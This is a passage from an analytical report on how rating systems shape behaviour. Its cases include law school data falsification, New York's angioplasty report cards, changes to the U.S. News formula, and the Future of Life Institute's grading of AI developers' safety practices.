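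Graduates of Thomas M. Cooley Law School in Michigan lost in a federal appeals court in 2013 for similar reasons. The school had published an average starting salary for "all graduates" that covered only those who had reported their pay. The judges agreed that this label was false, but ruled against the graduates because they could have seen from other numbers in the same report that the average didn't cover everyone. Graduates of Widener's law school got past an early attempt to dismiss their case, but in 2016 another federal appeals court refused to let them sue as a group. The graduates would have had to show that the job figures had raised tuition for every student, including those who went on to get good legal jobs.

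Anna Alaburda, who graduated from Thomas Jefferson School of Law in San Diego in 2008, was the first to get such a case to a jury. She said the school had counted part-time and nonlegal jobs to make its employment rate look good. The school admitted some clerical mistakes but denied lying, and its lawyers pointed out that she had turned down a job offer from a law firm. In March 2016, the jury decided for the school, nine to three.

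In these cases, the courts asked whether a school had made a false statement, whether a reasonable applicant would have relied on it, and how much money the applicant had lost as a result. An average can meet that legal standard and still mislead many applicants, so the decisions don't show that the figures were fair. The appeals judges in New York also expected applicants to find information that was often unavailable, because many schools did not publish a breakdown of their graduates' jobs.

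Stretching a definition was much safer for a law school than inventing a number. Public criticism and tighter reporting rules did more than the courts to stop schools from stretching definitions. But the ABA's first response to the Illinois scandal also focused on lying. The ABA Journal article *U of Illinois Law School Admits To Six Years of False LSAT/GPA* reports that the association told a committee to draft penalties, including fines and loss of accreditation, for schools that intentionally misreport job placement.

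### A dean in prison

The most serious case involved Moshe Porat, dean of the Fox School of Business at Temple University in Philadelphia from 1996 to 2018. From at least 2010, he had subordinates send false data to U.S. News and other rankings publishers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Moshe Porat, et al*. For example, Fox told U.S. News that all the new students in its online business degree had submitted scores on the standard admissions test, when most had not. It also overstated students' undergraduate grades.

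Based on the false data, U.S. News ranked the online program first in the country every year from 2015 to 2018, and Porat advertised the ranking to applicants and donors. Financial Advisor's *Former Temple University business school dean convicted of fraud* quotes prosecutors as saying that the growth in enrollment brought in millions of dollars a year in extra tuition.

A jury convicted Porat of fraud and conspiracy in November 2021. Times Higher Education's *Temple business school dean convicted of falsifying rankings* (2021) describes his trial as the first of an American campus administrator accused of using false data to boost rankings. The judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors had wanted up to 11 years, and the judge also refused to make him pay Temple $5.5 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Temple’s former business school dean was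 sentenced to 14 months* (2022). A professor and a finance manager who had helped him pleaded guilty and got probation. The criminal case ended in 2025 when the Supreme Court declined to review his conviction, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court won’t review the fraud conviction of former dean* (2025).

Prosecutors succeeded where the New York Law School graduates had failed because Porat's figures were untrue. They could compare what Fox had reported with its own student records and show that Porat had ordered the false reports to attract money from students and donors. Temple paid millions more to settle with state and federal investigators and with former students. Like the law graduates, the Fox students said their school had misled them, and they also complained that the scandal had devalued their degrees.

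### How many were never caught

In 2011, two of about 200 accredited law schools, or 1 percent, were exposed for falsifying admissions data. How many schools actually cheated depends on how likely a cheating school was to be exposed. If the chance was 50 percent, about four schools were cheating, and if it was 5 percent, about 40 were. Nobody knows the chance, so the two cases don't show whether falsification was rare or common.

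The cases that came to light are also unlikely to be typical. The Illinois investigation began with a tip, so it depended on someone noticing a discrepancy and being willing to report it. A five-point exaggeration is easier to notice than a one-point one, and a false test score is easier to prove than a generous definition of employment. A string of scandals can also result from closer scrutiny, so the number of schools caught could rise even while cheating declines.

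To estimate what share of schools report false data, auditors would have to choose schools at random and compare their figures with original records. If they checked 30 schools and found no false data, as many as one in ten of all schools could still be reporting it, at the usual 95% confidence level. New York's chart reviews come closer to this kind of audit than anything in legal education did at the time, but the published accounts don't give an error rate for each hospital that readers could use to correct its grade. Publishers of AI scorecards also can't tell how often their data are wrong when they rely on companies' unverified claims about themselves.

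### The hospitals that sued their grader

In a recent lawsuit, hospitals accused the Leapfrog Group of making up data. Leapfrog, a nonprofit founded by large employers, gives American hospitals safety grades from A to F, based on federal data and its own voluntary survey. In 2024 it began giving low default scores to hospitals that didn't respond to the survey, according to Hoodline's *Palm Beach judge smacks down Leapfrog grades in win for Tenet* (2026).

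Five Florida hospitals owned by Tenet Healthcare sued Leapfrog Group in April 2025. Leapfrog says their grades that spring were three Fs and two Ds. On March 6, 2026, Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled that the scoring method "has no scientific basis" and violated Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals* (2026). He ordered Leapfrog to take down the five hospitals' grades and send corrections, but awarded no damages.

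In *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder*, Binder (2026) called the ruling a threat to patient safety and said the disputed rule was unlikely to have changed the hospitals' overall grades. If she is right, federal data alone would have put the hospitals near the bottom, and the ruling has deprived local patients of a useful warning. But when a hospital doesn't answer a question, its true answer is unknown, and readers would naturally have mistaken a low score for a measurement.

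Leapfrog faced a real problem in deciding how to score missing answers. If a publisher leaves them out or fills them in with the average, any hospital that expects a below-average score does better by not answering. If the publisher fills them in with the worst possible score, almost any hospital gains by answering, but the grade then partly measures willingness to take part. U.S. News had similarly discouraged law schools from withholding data by estimating the missing figures too low.

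A publisher can defend a default score if it has evidence for it. Leapfrog could take hospitals that began answering the survey, compare their answers with their earlier results on federal measures, and use the relationship to estimate the missing answers. Hospitals that don't respond may well be worse than average, since those with good results have more reason to report them. That would justify a somewhat lower estimate, but not necessarily the lowest score for all of them. A publisher can also grade a hospital on the federal data alone and state beside the grade that the hospital declined to answer the survey.

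Leapfrog appealed and argued that the ruling affects free speech (Southwick, 2026, *Leapfrog Group's legal battle over hospital report cards*). On June 17, 2026, a federal judge rejected a request from Leapfrog. WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026) calls the request an appeal, but it was probably made to the trial court, because panels of several judges normally decide federal appeals. Leapfrog had changed how it grades hospitals by the time the judge rejected the request.

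## What happened when the rating rules changed

When a state or a magazine changes its rating rules, the same doctors and schools face different incentives. If their behavior then changes, and the behavior of those under other rules does not, the rating probably caused the change. That conclusion can still be wrong if something else changed in the same year.

New York changed its angioplasty report in 2006 by leaving out some of the patients most likely to die. U.S. News has changed its law school formula many times, most drastically in 2023, after many schools refused to cooperate.

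### Leaving out patients in shock

New York officials worried that cardiologists were avoiding patients in cardiogenic shock. Zimmet reports in *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* that more than 40 percent of these patients die after angioplasty, compared with about 0.6 percent of patients who have a planned one. One shock patient therefore adds as many expected deaths to a cardiologist's record as almost 70 planned cases. Risk adjustment should allow for this, but many cardiologists did not trust it.

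The exclusion covers only refractory shock, in which the circulation keeps failing despite treatment, so patients whose shock responds to treatment still count. The cardiologist Sripal Bangalore explained in Healio's *Rates of invasive treatment for cardiogenic shock lag in NY* (2016) that doctors must prove the shock before the procedure begins. The state tried the rule in 2006 and 2007 and made it permanent in 2008, so some papers date the change to 2006 and others to 2008.

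In New York, the number of patients in refractory shock who had angioplasty rose quickly after the state stopped counting their deaths in its ratings. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) gives the state's count as 83 in 2005, the last year in which these deaths counted. The numbers for the next three years were 133, 146 and 138, on average about two thirds higher than in 2005, and by 2013 there were 236. The number of angioplasty patients with nonrefractory shock, whose deaths still counted, hardly rose.

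That contrast is good evidence that the report card had been holding cardiologists back, because the same doctors in the same hospitals were treating both groups. It is unlikely that doctors had simply started to record ordinary shock as refractory, because that would have shrunk the nonrefractory group and lowered the refractory group's death rate by adding milder cases. The refractory group's death rate rose from 33.7 percent to between 45 and 50 percent. Relabeling could produce that pattern only if doctors did it mainly for patients who went on to die, and the requirement to prove shock beforehand makes this difficult.

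*Public reporting of percutaneous coronary interventions* describes a survey in which New York cardiologists gave the same account, saying they felt more likely to perform angioplasty on patients in refractory shock after the exclusion.

### Two comparisons with other states

In 2016, two teams of cardiologists compared New York with states that had not made this change, and their results seem to conflict.

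James McCabe and his co-authors studied 45,977 heart attack patients in shock from 2002 through 2012, of whom 11,298 were in New York and the rest in California, Massachusetts, Michigan and New Jersey. In New York, the share who had angioplasty rose from 30.5 percent before 2006 to 39.7 percent afterward. Adjusted for differences between patients, the increase was 28 percent, compared with 9 percent in the other four states, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016). The share of New York patients who died in the hospital fell from 47.1 to 35.5 percent, an adjusted drop of 24 percent, compared with 9 percent elsewhere.

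*Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016) used a national sample of hospital stays to match 1,063 shock patients in New York with 1,063 similar patients in Michigan, which does not publish angioplasty results.

| Share of shock patients who had | 2002–2005 | 2006–2007 (trial exclusion) | 2008–2011 (permanent exclusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
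| Angioplasty, New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Angioplasty, Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |
| Any invasive procedure, New York | 59.7% | 70.9% | 73.8% |
| Any invasive procedure, Michigan | 64.4% | 80.5% | 78.6% |

Here "any invasive procedure" means angioplasty, bypass surgery or catheterization.

The teams agree almost exactly about what happened in New York but differ over what would have happened there without the new rule. McCabe and his co-authors assumed New York would have followed the average of four other states, and by that standard angioplasty increased three times as much as expected. If New York would instead have followed Michigan, the exclusion seems to have achieved nothing. Angioplasty rose by about 17 percentage points in Michigan and 10 in New York, and the share of patients who had any invasive procedure rose by 14 points in both.

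Both assumptions have problems. Michigan is a single state, where angioplasty may have become more common for local reasons, and about 1,000 patients over ten years is a small sample. The odds of having angioplasty rose by 50 percent in New York (margin of error 12 to 101 percent) and by 93 percent in Michigan (45 to 156 percent), so chance could easily explain Michigan's larger increase. McCabe's group of states is much bigger, but it includes Massachusetts, which published angioplasty results and changed its own rules in late 2005 to reassure cardiologists. Including it would tend to make the effect in New York look too small.

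The choice of Michigan can't be the whole explanation, because Bangalore and colleagues got largely similar results when they used California or New Jersey instead. The teams also differed in how they selected patients and adjusted for the patients' health. McCabe's much larger study, together with New York's own counts, makes it likely that the exclusion led to more angioplasty. But the two teams agree that New York did not catch up with other states.

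Bangalore thought the strict definition of shock explained the remaining gap better than lingering caution did. McCabe's figures support this. They imply that roughly 400 shock patients a year had angioplasty in New York after 2006, while the state was excluding about 140, so most of the patients whom hospitals recorded as being in shock could still count against a cardiologist.

### Did the exclusion save lives?

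McCabe's co-author Robert Yeh said the drop in deaths suggested that the new policy had changed doctors' behavior and might have improved public health. If New York had followed the trend in the other four states from its own starting point, about 33 percent of its shock patients would have had angioplasty and about 43 percent would have died. The adjusted figures after the exclusion were about 39 and 36 percent. That is six more procedures and seven fewer deaths per 100 patients, so the extra angioplasties could not explain the whole difference even if each had saved a life.

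Some of the improvement may have come from a change in which patients hospitals recorded as being in shock. Once proof of shock could remove a death from a cardiologist's published results, doctors had more reason to look for shock and record it. If hospitals then recorded milder cases as shock, a larger share of shock patients would survive even if treatment stayed the same.

There is some evidence that doctors were looking harder for signs that patients qualified for the exclusion. Right heart catheterization, a test that measures pressure inside the heart, is one way to show this. Zimmet reports that the share of shock patients who had the test rose significantly after the rule changed, even though the test was becoming less common among heart attack patients as a whole. Some of the shock patients may have benefited from the test, but the timing suggests that doctors were also thinking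 about the rule.

### Cardiac arrest and coma

In 2010 New York began to leave out of its ratings some patients who were in a coma after their hearts had stopped. In *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*, Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017) studied 26,379 heart attack patients with cardiac arrest, treated in New York and several other states before and after the change. Patients in New York were 21 percent less likely than those elsewhere to have angioplasty before the change and 18 percent less likely afterward, a small improvement that chance could explain. Deaths did not fall faster in New York than in the other states.

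It is unclear why only one exclusion worked. One possible reason is that a cardiologist can establish shock before starting, while the later exclusion required documented brain damage from lack of oxygen. In the first hour after a cardiac arrest, nobody may know whether the patient will wake up, so the cardiologist can't count on the exclusion when deciding what to do. Many of these patients may also have gone without angioplasty because their doctors thought it was hopeless, and changing what the state published would not alter that.

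More recent hospital records are consistent with this. *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Adi, Ramsis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed patients treated at 11 hospitals from 2016 to 2022 who were in shock after the type of heart attack in which an artery is usually completely blocked. Doctors used invasive treatment in 87 percent of cases. In the rest, the most common charted reasons for withholding it were unclear neurological status (35 percent), the wishes of the patient or family (29 percent) and other serious illness (25 percent).

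Adi and colleagues concluded that risk aversion still seemed to play a role for many patients. Their data are consistent with this but provide little evidence for it. All three reasons are medically legitimate, and a doctor who was thinking about a published death rate would not write that in a chart. "Unclear neurological status" could be an honest doubt or an excuse. Of the patients who got invasive treatment, 27 percent died, compared with 81 percent of those who did not. But doctors had held back from treating older and sicker patients invasively, so most of that difference may have nothing to do with the treatment.

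### The patients nobody grades

Excluding patients from the published grades removes a reason to refuse them, but also a reason to treat them well. If 45 to 50 percent of the 236 patients excluded in 2013 died, more than 100 deaths counted in no published grade. A hospital that lost 60 percent of these patients would look the same to the public as one that lost 30 percent. A cardiologist could also perform hopeless procedures without affecting the published figures. The state still collects the records, so its analysts can look for such problems even though patients can't.

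Leaving the sickest patients out of a doctor's grade can also make the grade less useful. Among New York's angioplasty patients in 2011 who had no shock, unstable circulation or very recent heart attack, only 0.65 percent died. A cardiologist with 200 such patients would expect 1.3 deaths, which is too few to distinguish a good doctor from a poor one.

The exclusion may not have been necessary to make the grades fair. Hannan and his co-authors recalculated the ratings for 2009 to 2013 with all shock patients included, and again with all of them left out. Rates under the different rules had a correlation of 0.99 for doctors and 0.92 for hospitals, according to Healio's *PCI mortality rates unaffected by inclusion of patients with cardiogenic shock* (2017). However, 10 to 15 percent of the doctors whose rates stood out as unusually high or low under one rule did not stand out under another.

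Shahian and colleagues describe other research in which hospitals with the sickest patients did slightly better than predicted. In a study of 624,286 angioplasty patients, for example, deaths at the fifth of hospitals with the highest-risk patients were 9 percent below the predicted number. They argue that doctors' fear of hard cases is largely mistaken. But the data include only patients whom doctors agreed to treat. If cardiologists turn away patients who look sicker than their records suggest, predicted deaths will be too high for the patients they treat, even though the doctors are right to fear treating the ones they refuse.

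Massachusetts found a way to protect doctors without leaving patients out of the ratings. After the state introduced public reporting in 2003, the share of angioplasty patients who were in shock fell from 2.28 to 1.29 percent in two years. In late 2005 it added a risk factor called "compassionate use" for patients who arrived in a coma, needed a machine to support their circulation or were being resuscitated as the procedure began. Only 96 patients met these criteria from 2005 to 2007, but 70 percent of them died. The ratings now accounted for that high risk of death, and by 2007 the share of patients in shock had risen to 1.7 percent. There was no comparison group, but a fall after one rule change and a rise after the next is harder to dismiss as a coincidence than a single shift would be.

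Massachusetts also allowed hospitals to claim that a patient was an exceptional risk and should be left out of their results. In 2009 a committee of doctors reviewed all 26 claims and accepted seven. In the report for 2014 it accepted 18 percent of claims. Some hospitals may have misunderstood the rule, but without the committee, most of the patients they excluded would not have met the state's criteria.

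Cardiovascular Business' *Public reporting of PCI may dissuade physicians from treating high-risk patients* describes an editorial in which three cardiologists agreed that strict criteria were needed to prevent gaming, but thought New York's exclusion still might not go far enough. They suggested that death after angioplasty may be the wrong measure for such different patients.

### Part-time law students

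Until 2009, law schools could keep weaker applicants out of their U.S. News figures by putting them into part-time programs. Those students could then switch to full-time study in their second year, according to ABA Journal's *U.S. News Considers Counting Part-Timers in Law School Rankings*. In 2009 the magazine began counting full-time and part-time students together. It said that some part-time programs existed "just for US News reporting purposes," as quoted in Turley's *New Law School Rankings* (2009).

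George Washington University, which had a large evening program, fell from 20th to 28th. Three of the five other top-50 schools with part-time programs also fell, though not as far, according to the student newspaper The GW Hatchet. Gregory Maggs, a senior associate dean, told the paper that part-time students usually scored only one or two points lower on the LSAT. If a quarter of the students score two points lower, including them reduces the average by half a point. But schools near the top were so close together that small differences could lower a school's rank by several places.

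Firsthand's *GW Law School Responds to Ranking Fall* (2009) reports that the school responded by deciding to admit fewer evening students. The ranking plainly drove this decision, since only the effect of evening students on the school's rank had changed. The applicants were no worse, and the school's teaching was the same.

That doesn't mean George Washington had been gaming the old rule. Its part-time program served people who had jobs, and U.S. News ranked it second in the country. Deans had warned that the magazine would hurt honest programs too. William Treanor, then dean of Fordham's law school, predicted that the pressure to end evening schools would become "overwhelming," according to Firsthand's *I, for one, welcome our US News overlords*. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported fears that the change would narrow a traditional route into law for minorities and working people, who tend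 to have lower LSAT scores. George Washington's decision shows that the fear was reasonable, though not how many evening places disappeared nationwide.

The new rule also left the transfer route open, because the magazine still ignored the scores of students who joined in the second year. In the rule's first year, Brooklyn Law School got around it by leaving out some of its part-time data, and ranked 61st of 184, according to ABA Journal's *US News 'Investigating' Brooklyn Law School's Ranking*. The school said it left the data out partly by mistake and partly because it disagreed with the magazine's method.

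### The boycott and the 2023 formula

In November 2022, the law schools at Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop giving U.S. News their data, and many others followed. The schools complained that the formula penalized them for helping students into public-interest careers and for giving need-based aid. Conklin (2025), in *The Politics of Prestige*, points out that they withdrew just after the Supreme Court heard arguments on affirmative action, and suggests that concern about diversity was a likely motive. A school that expected to rely less on test scores would want a ranking that gave those scores less weight. But the timing is only circumstantial evidence, and law deans had been making the same complaints about the formula for many years.

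Schools that had earlier refused to send U.S. News data had only hurt their own ranks, but this time U.S. News changed the formula. In January 2023 it told the deans of 188 schools that it would give reputation surveys less weight and stop counting spending per student, according to Excess of Democracy's *Who's likely to benefit from the new USNWR law school rankings formula?*. It would rely on data that schools already had to report to the ABA, so it could rank a school that sent it nothing.

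The table compares the formula used for most of the 2000s and 2010s with the one that Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026) gives for the latest edition. The weights were the same in 2025.

| Indicator | Classic formula | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by deans and professors | 25% | 12.5% |
| Ratings by lawyers and judges | 15% | 12.5% |
| Admissions test scores | 12.5% | 5% |
| Undergraduate grades | 10% | 4% |
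| Share of applicants accepted | 2.5% | 1% |
| Employment | 18% | 33% |
| Passing the bar exam | 2% | 25% |
| Spending per student | 11.25% | 0% |
| Students per teacher | 3% | 5% |
| Library | 0.75% | 2% |

Jobs and bar results now make up 58 percent of the score, up from 20 percent. They matter far more to students than a school's spending or its reputation among professors. Dropping the spending figure also ended the reward for tricks such as the University of Illinois counting its research databases at list price.

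The spending figure had given Yale an almost unbeatable lead. LexBlog shows that the leading schools' LSAT scores differed by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. On the main spending figure, which had a weight of 9 percent, Yale was nearly one standard deviation ahead of the next school. That lead counted about four times as much in the ranking as the whole difference in LSAT scores among these schools.

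Spivey Consulting's *How does U.S. News actually rank law schools?* explains that an indicator's real influence can differ from its published weight, because the magazine standardizes and rescales the figures before adding them up. LSAT scores also still matter indirectly, through their link with bar results.

### Yale loses first place

The new formula made ranks less stable. Within hours of its release, Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame, noticed that schools' scores would be closer together and their ranks more volatile. In 2024 U.S. News began to average jobs and bar results over two years. TaxProf Blog's *Did U.S. News Change Its Law School Rankings Methodology* (2024) raises the possibility that it did so to save Cornell and New York University from a steeper fall. Averaging is sensible when classes are small, and New York State pools three years of surgeons' results for the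 same reason. But a publisher that changes its rules after a surprising result is likely to be suspected of protecting particular schools.

Ranks still moved a good deal in 2026, although the weights had not changed. Of the 51 schools in the top 50 (there was a tie for 49th), 44 had changed rank since 2025. This was 86 percent, compared with about 68 percent in a typical year around 2000. Utah fell 13 places and Alabama rose ten. Stanford took first place alone, and Yale fell to a tie for second with Chicago. Above the Law says Yale had been first, alone or tied, since the rankings began.

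Yale's employment figures help explain this. TaxProf Blog (2026) lists the share of each school's graduates in the kinds of job or study that earn full credit, averaged over two classes. Texas A&M came first with 100 percent, Chicago eighth with 98.6, Stanford 25th with 96.8 and Yale 40th with 95.2. Yale's graduates surely don't have worse prospects than those of 39 other schools. When almost every graduate of a good school finds full-credit work, the figure no longer shows how good the jobs are, and a handful of people determine the differences between schools. If a school in Yale's position has 200 graduates a year, four more in full-credit jobs over two years would raise it from 40th to 31st on this indicator.

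Some lawyers think the ranking is now worthless. TaxProf Blog's *Law School Boycotts Made the U.S. News Rankings a Joke* (2025) repeats Above the Law's complaint that the boycott, and the changes U.S. News made in response, ruined a useful list. Surprising results are weak evidence that the ranking got worse, because the familiar order of law schools came partly from decades of U.S. News rankings, and a better ranking might well differ from it. The ranking's dependence on a few graduates' jobs is a more serious problem.

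### Jobs that the school pays for

A law school can also hire its own unemployed graduates or pay for them to work elsewhere. At first these jobs counted like any others, but the ABA later required schools to report them separately, and U.S. News gave them less credit. In 2023 U.S. News partly reversed this and began giving full credit for school-funded fellowships that are full-time, last at least a year and either require passing the bar or make use of a law degree. It also gives full credit for graduates who go on to further study.

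There is a good argument for the change. A graduate who spends a year representing poor tenants has a real legal job, whoever pays the salary, and the old discount discouraged schools from funding such work. Requiring the job to last a year also stops schools from using the cheapest way to inflate the count, employing graduates for a few weeks around the date it was taken.

U.S. News removed spending from the formula, but a rich school can now improve its rank by funding jobs for its graduates. A school with 200 graduates a year, 90.9 percent of them in full-credit jobs, would place about 81st for employment on the 2026 list. If it spent $600,000 a year on $60,000 fellowships for ten graduates who would otherwise be unemployed, its rate would rise to 95.9 percent and it would move up to 33rd. The magazine counts jobs ten months after graduation, so the rate doesn't show whether the ten graduates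 find other work when their fellowships end.

According to Muller's blog, Excess of Democracy (2023), schools might respond to the new weights by hiring more career counselors, steering graduates toward particular types of job, reconsidering how they classify jobs or reviewing the positions they fund themselves. Muller says he has not checked whether schools are doing any of this. More counselors would probably be an improvement, at least if they spend their time with students.

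Schools have the most room to stretch the rules when they classify what graduates are doing. A job that doesn't require passing the bar earns full credit if a law degree is an advantage in it, and people can honestly disagree about whether a degree helps a compliance officer or a sales manager. A school could also enroll unemployed graduates in its own master's program, since further study counts too. Nobody has shown that schools use these loopholes widely.

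U.S. News sorts graduates into 45 types of job and outcome but does not reveal the exact weight of each, according to TaxProf Blog. Ederer, Holden and Meyer's theory suggests that hidden weights can discourage people from concentrating on whatever is easiest. Secrecy probably won't help much here, because the magazine says which outcomes earn full credit, so every school knows what to aim for.

### Whether closing one route opened another

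In both fields, people responded to the exact wording of the new rules. Cardiologists treated more patients in refractory shock, whose deaths no longer counted, but hardly any more patients in milder shock. George Washington's law school cut evening admissions once evening students' scores began to count.

Closing one way to game the ratings led to more new gaming in law schools than in heart care. New York's exclusion for patients in shock covered about 0.25 percent of angioplasties in its first three years, so even a doctor who abused it could not have hidden many deaths. Doctors also had to prove shock before they began the procedure. Massachusetts let hospitals claim exceptional risk, which was vaguer, but a committee read every claim, and most did not meet the state's criteria. Law schools had more freedom because they choose their students months in advance and can reorganize a whole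 program around a new rule.

New York also removed a penalty without adding a reward elsewhere. U.S. News can't do that by changing its weights, because they always add up to 100 percent and a school gains as much from a higher rank as it did before. When the magazine took weight away from reputation, test scores and spending, it gave schools more reason both to improve their job and bar results and to game them. Students will still probably gain if schools move money from glossy magazines for other schools' deans to bar preparation.

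## What AI developer scorecards measure and how companies have scored

Scorecards of AI developers resemble the U.S. News ranking more than New York's heart surgery reports, because they mostly grade policies and practices instead of results. The best known, the AI Safety Index, comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. The institute has published four editions since December 2024. The latest as of early December 2026, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, came out in July and covers nine companies.

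### From evidence to letter grades

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, research papers, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey sent to the companies. They sorted this evidence into six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside reviewers, mostly professors of computer science or specialists in AI policy, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about.

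An A counts as 4.0, a B as 3.0 and so on, with about 0.3 added for a plus or taken off for a minus. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. The indicators inside a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer can treat a poor whistleblower policy as decisive while another gives it little weight. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

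Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.88 and 0.87. Elon Musk's xAI (0.65), China's DeepSeek (0.47) and France's Mistral (0.33) failed. The best grade in any domain was Anthropic's B+ for information sharing. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

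Reviewers grade against fixed standards, so all nine companies could raise their grades at once, whereas a law school can rise in the U.S. News ranking only if another falls.

### What the 37 indicators record

The table sorts the 37 indicators into classes by the main thing each records, using the institute's short definitions. The third column shows the share of the overall grade each class would determine if reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally.

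| What the indicator records | Number | Share of grade | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices | 15 | 39% | Tests for dangerous abilities; trials of how much AI helps people do harm; independent review of safety tests; outside testing before release; rewards for finding flaws; protection of safeguards against retraining; watermarks; user privacy; military work; monitoring of AI used inside the company; safety research; support for outside research; reporting of incidents; warnings about extreme risks; positions on regulation |
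| Published documents and formal rules | 11 | 39% | Four parts of the safety framework; strategy for existential safety; legal structure; openness of the whistleblower policy; quality of that policy; standing instructions given to the model; description of its intended behavior; account of how testers drew out its full abilities |
| Signatures, endorsements and questionnaires | 5 | 8% | European Union code of practice; commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit; 2025 statement on superintelligence; reports to a G7 process; the institute's own survey |
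| Test scores | 4 | 7% | Two Stanford benchmarks; TrustLLM; tests from the Center for AI Safety |
| Outcomes | 2 | 6% | Major safety incidents and the company's response; treatment of whistleblowers |

A few placements are debatable, because reporting incidents to governments involves both a policy and a track record, and military work can lead to deaths. But moving both to the last row would raise the number of outcomes only to four, and their share to about 10 percent.

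The institute often has to rely on what companies report about the practices in the first row. It says it cannot independently verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It also struggles to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about good ones. Some important practices are missing. For example, companies rarely reveal what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the institute can't grade that spending.

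New York could grade surgeons on deaths because enough bypass patients die to allow a comparison. The disasters that worry the institute most have not happened, so it has to grade companies on how they prepare for them. It does have evidence about smaller harms. Reviewers marked down xAI over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of minors, and criticized Meta over child safety failures that led to a $375 million jury finding. But nobody has adjusted the counts of such incidents for how many people use each product or how vulnerable those users are. A company with a billion users will probably have more incidents than one with a million, even if its product is safer.

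Answering the survey is itself an indicator, and the answers supply evidence for other indicators. Google DeepMind used the survey to share a whistleblower policy that it had not published. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, going from no credit to full credit for the survey alone would add 0.4 to a company's grade in that domain and 0.07 to its overall score. A change that small can affect a letter grade, since OpenAI lost its C+ in 2026 over a drop of 0.03.

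### Grades over four editions

In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), seven experts graded six companies. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* counted 42 indicators, and United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* gives grades for several companies other than Meta. The institute published the next two editions, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, in 2025. The table follows five companies that appeared in all four editions.

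| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D− | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Companies graded* | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
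| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

All five companies' grades rose between the first two editions. The companies may have become more careful, but the institute also cut the number of indicators by about a fifth and changed the panel, so the grades alone can't show how much the companies improved.

Later changes were smaller and easier to follow. In December 2025, the institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attack and added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. It also added three indicators for signing or endorsing something, for a total of five. In July 2026, it added indicators for major safety incidents and military use to the current harms domain. Meta's grade in that domain fell from D+ to D−. Reviewers cited its record on child safety, which the new indicator for major safety incidents covers, so part of the fall may reflect the change in indicators rather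 than a change in Meta's conduct.

OpenAI's fall from C+ to C means very little. Its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, and the boundary is 2.3. In the latest edition, 2.28 is still labelled a C+ in the text but a C on the scorecard. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, the drop could have come from about four of them marking OpenAI one step lower in a single domain, such as B− instead of B.

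Grades for risk assessment show how hard it is to separate companies' conduct from reviewers' standards. The six indicators stayed the same between the last two editions, but six of the eight companies graded in both received lower grades. Anthropic and OpenAI fell from B to C+, and all three Chinese companies fell to an F. Two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined. If the two who left were more generous than the others, grades would have fallen without any change in the companies' conduct.

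Some of the decline may still be real. In July 2025, the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials that used human participants to test whether AI helps people create biological dangers. A year later, it found that no company had run such trials on the main models it graded. Reviewers may also expect more thorough testing as models become more capable.

DeepSeek's scores are the least stable, going from 0.37 (F) to 1.02 (D) and then down to 0.47 (F) within a year. The institute acknowledged in July 2025 that its indicators favored the voluntary disclosures common in the West, and by December it was giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. The summary may explain the rise, but reviewers still had it when the score fell. DeepSeek still had no published safety framework and did not answer the survey for either of the last two editions.

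The institute could measure this kind of drift by giving new reviewers some evidence from an earlier edition without telling them the old panel's grades. Lower grades for the same evidence would mean the standards had changed.

### Fuller frameworks and weaker pledges

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. Early versions often included a promise to stop developing or releasing a model under certain conditions. By July 2026, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened these promises, though their frameworks had become more detailed in other ways.

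| Company | Earlier pledge | Later wording | Safety framework grade, December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training of larger models or delay release whenever its safety procedures could not keep up (2023) | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (2026) | C+ to B− |
| OpenAI | Release only models whose remaining risk it rated medium or lower | Halt development at the highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but possibly adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (April 2025) | C+ to C+ |
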